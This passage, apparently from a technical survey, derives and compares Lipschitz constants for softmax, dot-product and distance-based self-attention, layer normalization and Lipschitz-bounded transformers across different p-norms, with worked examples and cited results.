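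The same paper describes all the matrices that satisfy its sharper 2-norm condition, and uses this to build implicit networks whose weights A depend on the input. One such network, with 134,000 parameters, reached 78.3 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 74.0 per cent for a monotone network with 172,000 parameters.

The extra flexibility weakens the certificate, because *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) shows that the solution of such a network is only locally Lipschitz in its input. When A changes with u, the effect on the hidden state is proportional to the size of that state, so the bound grows with the largest state in the region. Certifying one of these networks therefore requires a separate bound around each input.

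## Softmax and attention in different norms

The layers in the earlier sections mostly apply fixed weights to their input. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also contain attention layers, which average the input using weights computed from the input itself. An input change therefore alters both the values in the average and their weights. The weights come from softmax, which turns scores x₁, …, x_n into positive numbers that sum to 1:

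s_i = e^(x_i) / (e^(x₁) + … + e^(x_n)).

### The constant of softmax

The Jacobian of softmax is diag(s) − s sᵀ. Row i has s_i(1 − s_i) on the diagonal and −s_i s_j elsewhere. The off-diagonal entries also have absolute values summing to s_i(1 − s_i), so the absolute row sum is

2 s_i (1 − s_i) ≤ 1/2.

The matrix is symmetric, so its column sums have the same upper bound. Softmax therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/2 in the infinity-norm and the 1-norm and, by the interpolation rule, in every p-norm between them.

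The norm of the softmax Jacobian reaches this limit of ½ when softmax has two outputs, both equal to ½. The Jacobian is then ¼ ((1, −1), (−1, 1)), which maps (1, −1) to (½, −½) and so halves its length in every p-norm.

Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that softmax has Lipschitz constant 1/2 in every p-norm. With more than two scores, the local constant in the 1-norm and the infinity-norm still equals 1/2 whenever one probability is 1/2. In the norms between them, it only approaches 1/2, because softmax never outputs exact zeros. The local constants at a single input can differ greatly between norms. If one probability is 1/2 and the other n − 1 share the rest equally, the local constant is 1/2 in the 1-norm and the infinity-norm, but only 1/4 + 1/(4(n − 1)) in the 2-norm.

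Many papers still use 1 instead of 1/2, which doubles the factor each softmax contributes to a bound. Nair lists nine of them, and Luo and colleagues make the same correction. Another paper used 1/4, which is too small in any p-norm. It is the largest possible entry of the Jacobian, so it is correct only for the 1→∞ norm. Nair also made small random changes to the attention scores of two language models and measured the ratio of the change in softmax output to the change in scores. The largest ratios were 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B, so softmax can come very close to the 1/2 bound on ordinary text.

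For a classifier, it is better to compute certificates before the final softmax. At the input (0, 1.2), the example network has a score difference of 3, which gives a certified radius of 0.5, the exact value. Softmax turns this score difference into a probability difference of 0.905. The probability difference changes at most half as fast as the score difference, so its Lipschitz constant in the infinity-norm is at most 3, and the certified radius is 0.30. Using a Lipschitz constant of 1 for softmax would reduce the radius to 0.15.

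### Dot-product attention

An attention layer receives N tokens, such as pieces of text or patches of an image, each represented by a vector x_i of D numbers. For each token it computes a weighted average

f_i = Σ_j P_ij x_j,

where softmax computes the weights P_i1, …, P_iN from the scores x_i · A x_j. The matrix A combines two learned matrices, which produce the "queries" and "keys". Further matrices multiply the averages, and several such "heads" usually run in parallel. The p-norm of the input treats all N · D numbers as one long vector.

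*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant in any p-norm. An example with three one-dimensional tokens, 0, t and −t, shows why. Let the score between two tokens be their product. The first token's scores are then all 0, so its weights are equal and its output is the average of the tokens, which is 0. The derivative of this output with respect to the first token is (1 + 2t²)/3, which grows without bound as t increases. It is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. With t = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.3 moves its output from 0 to about 9.5.

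The derivative of self-attention can be arbitrarily large even though softmax has a finite Lipschitz constant. Moving the first token changes its scores at a rate proportional to t, and the resulting change in the weights is multiplied by values of size t. In general, the derivative contains the variance of the tokens under the attention weights, and this variance is unbounded.

Changing the norm cannot give a finite Lipschitz bound when an entry of the Jacobian can grow without limit, because every induced p-norm of a matrix is at least as large as the absolute value of each entry. For a fixed number of tokens, the norm conversions from the section on random networks lead to the same conclusion.

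### Attention based on distance

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with a negative squared distance,

−‖Wᵀx_i − Wᵀx_j‖₂² / √m,

where m is the number of entries in each query. They use the same matrix W for queries and keys, and also multiply the output by W Wᵀ/√m. A token's score with itself is then 0, the highest possible score, and tokens far away receive exponentially little weight. With different matrices for queries and keys, all the other tokens could be equally far from a query and still widely spread, and the variance would again be unlimited.

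Suppose each token is a single number and W = 1. The variance under token i's weights is at most its average squared distance to the other tokens. If z_j is the distance to token j, this average is

Σ z_j² e^(−z_j²) / (1 + Σ e^(−z_j²)),

with both sums over the other tokens. It is largest when they are all equally far away. The maximum c satisfies c · e^(c+1) = N − 1 and grows slightly more slowly than ln N. It is 2.6 for 100 tokens and 4.4 for 1,001.

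For one head, before the remaining matrices, the bounds are

- L_∞ ≤ (4c + 1/√m) · ‖W‖∞ ‖Wᵀ‖∞
- L_2 ≤ √(N/m) · (4c + 1) · ‖W‖₂².

The infinity-norm bound grows like ln N, where N is the number of tokens, and the 2-norm bound grows like √N · ln N. For 1,001 tokens of one number each, with W = 1, the bounds are 18.7 and 591.

The infinity-norm bound was also more useful in practice. If a layer f has a Lipschitz constant below 1 in any norm, the map x + f(x) is invertible, so Kim and colleagues could choose the norm with the smaller bound. They divided their distance-attention layer by its infinity-norm bound and trained it to predict text one character at a time. With a fixed learning rate, ordinary attention reached its lowest test loss, 1.017, with 8 layers and failed to train beyond 10 layers. Distance attention reached 1.008 with 12 layers, and the divided version reached 1.029 with 16.

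### The source of the factor √N

To test their bounds, Kim and colleagues searched for inputs with the largest possible Jacobian norm, starting from 50 random inputs for each sequence length. Each token was a single number, and they set W = 1. For sequences of 100 to 1,000 tokens, the largest infinity-norm they found grew at about the same rate as the bound. The remaining gap could be because the search missed larger values or because the constant in the bound is too large.

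For one-number tokens, consider an input with one token at 0, half the others at √(1 + c) and the rest at −√(1 + c). The absolute row sum for the token at 0 is 4c − 1 + 2/(1 + c), so the bound of 4c + 1 exceeds L_∞ by less than 2. For 1,001 tokens, L_∞ lies between 17.1 and 18.7.

In the 2-norm, the search results varied more but seemed to grow like ln N rather than √N · ln N. The proof bounds each output token separately and allows for one input change that moves all N outputs at their maximum rates. Kim and colleagues say this step may be loose, and they leave open whether it can be improved.

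The 1-norm shows that it can, at least for one-number tokens. L_1 depends on the column sums of the Jacobian, which measure how strongly one token affects all the outputs together. Only nearby tokens give it much weight, and if there are many of them, they also divide their attention among one another. The total attention that one token receives therefore stays below a fixed limit, whatever N is. Splitting the line into intervals of length ½ and adding up their contributions gives L_1 ≤ 36 for 1,001 tokens, and this bound grows only like ln N. By interpolation,

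L_2 ≤ √(36 · 18.7) ≈ 26,

compared with 591 from the original proof. In the explicit input above, the derivative of the first output with respect to its own token is 9.0, so L_2 is at least that large. The factor √N therefore comes from the proof in this case.

The same derivative is always more than 2c, so L_1 also grows at least as fast as ln N. Kim and colleagues cite Vuckovic and colleagues' 1-norm bound of order √(D ln N), which must therefore depend on other assumptions.

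The interval argument extends to any fixed token dimension, but its constant grows rapidly with that dimension. If the dimension can grow with N, L_2 can grow faster. In one example, the scores are negative squared distances and the output matrix is the identity. There are k tokens at the origin and k² others on separate axes, each at distance √(ln k). Each outer token gives at least a third of its attention to the central tokens. Moving all the central tokens by δ along an unused axis changes the input by √k · δ in the 2-norm and the outputs by at least k · δ/3. L_2 is therefore at least √k/3, or about N^(1/4)/3. This is only 3.3 for 10,100 tokens, so the growth matters little at ordinary sequence lengths.

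### Dot-product attention on bounded inputs

Ordinary attention does have a Lipschitz constant if the tokens cannot be arbitrarily large. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, show that its 2-norm constant then grows at most like √N, and that this rate is tight for reasonable sequence lengths. If each token has length at most R, the bound is

√3 · ‖W_V‖₂ · √(‖A‖₂² R⁴ (4N + 1) + N),

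where W_V is the matrix that multiplies the averages. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) uses these results and specifies the Frobenius norm, which is the 2-norm of all N · D entries.

Here the factor √N comes from the layer itself. Suppose almost every token puts nearly all its attention weight on the same token. Moving that token by δ then moves almost all N outputs by about δ. The output change is about N times the input change in the 1-norm, about √N times in the 2-norm, and about equal to it in the infinity-norm. If the scores are bounded, no single token can receive most of the attention in a very long sequence. Castin and colleagues prove a separate bound for this case that does not depend on N.

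In the infinity-norm, the bound does not depend on N. For scalar tokens between −R and R, with scores a · x_i · x_j, the absolute row sums of the Jacobian are at most 1 + 2|a|R². The table shows how fast the constants can grow with N.

| Layer | 1-norm | 2-norm | Infinity-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, all inputs | no finite constant | no finite constant | no finite constant |
| Dot product, bounded tokens | N | √N | no growth |
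| Distance, fixed token size | ln N | ln N | ln N |

The second row applies while one token can still attract most of the attention.

Other recent bounds also use the 2-norm. Luo and colleagues describe a 2024 bound by Hu and colleagues that grows like N² around a given input, and a 2025 bound by Yudin and colleagues that uses the actual attention weights:

‖W_V‖₂ · (‖P‖₂ + 2 ‖X‖₂² ‖A‖₂ · max_i ‖diag(P_i) − P_i P_iᵀ‖₂).

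Here X is the matrix of tokens, and P_i is row i of the weight matrix P. The last factor is the norm of the softmax Jacobian, which is at most 1/2 and is much smaller when a token attends almost entirely to one other token or evenly to many. The first term, ‖P‖₂, can still approach √N when all tokens attend to the same one.

LipsFormer, a transformer from 2023, scales queries and keys to limit the attention scores. Nair uses the smaller softmax constant to remove a factor of 2 from LipsFormer's 2-norm bound, but the leading term still grows like N².

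Most transformers already limit the size of the tokens through layer normalization, which subtracts a token's mean and divides by √(σ² + ε), where σ² is the variance of its entries. However, layer normalization can itself have a large Lipschitz constant. If all entries of a token are equal, σ² is 0, and normalization multiplies any small differences introduced between them by 1/√ε. With the common setting ε = 0.00001, the 2-norm constant is about 316. The 1-norm and infinity-norm constants at such a token are nearly twice as large, because subtracting the mean from a token with D entries has norm 2(D − 1)/D in both.

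### Transformers with enforced bounds

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) removes layer normalization and limits the weight matrices throughout training. It measures a change by the largest root-mean-square size of the change in any token. This combines the 2-norm within tokens with the infinity-norm across them, which avoids the factor √N from many tokens attending to one. In this norm, the paper's attention layer has Lipschitz constant 1 for inputs of norm at most 1.

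A small transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted the next token in Shakespeare's text with 60 per cent accuracy. On internet text, a model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21.2 per cent, compared with 39.4 per cent for an unconstrained model. Matching the unconstrained model's accuracy raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to be useful for certification. Like a layer product, this bound combines separate worst cases, and the network seems to stay far from them. Its largest activation on one batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model.

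None of these transformer studies reports certified accuracy in the 1-norm or the infinity-norm. Kim and colleagues measured prediction quality and training stability. Newhouse and colleagues tested robustness with 2-norm attacks, but on a fully connected image classifier, not a transformer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz-bounded transformers better suited to stable training than to certification.
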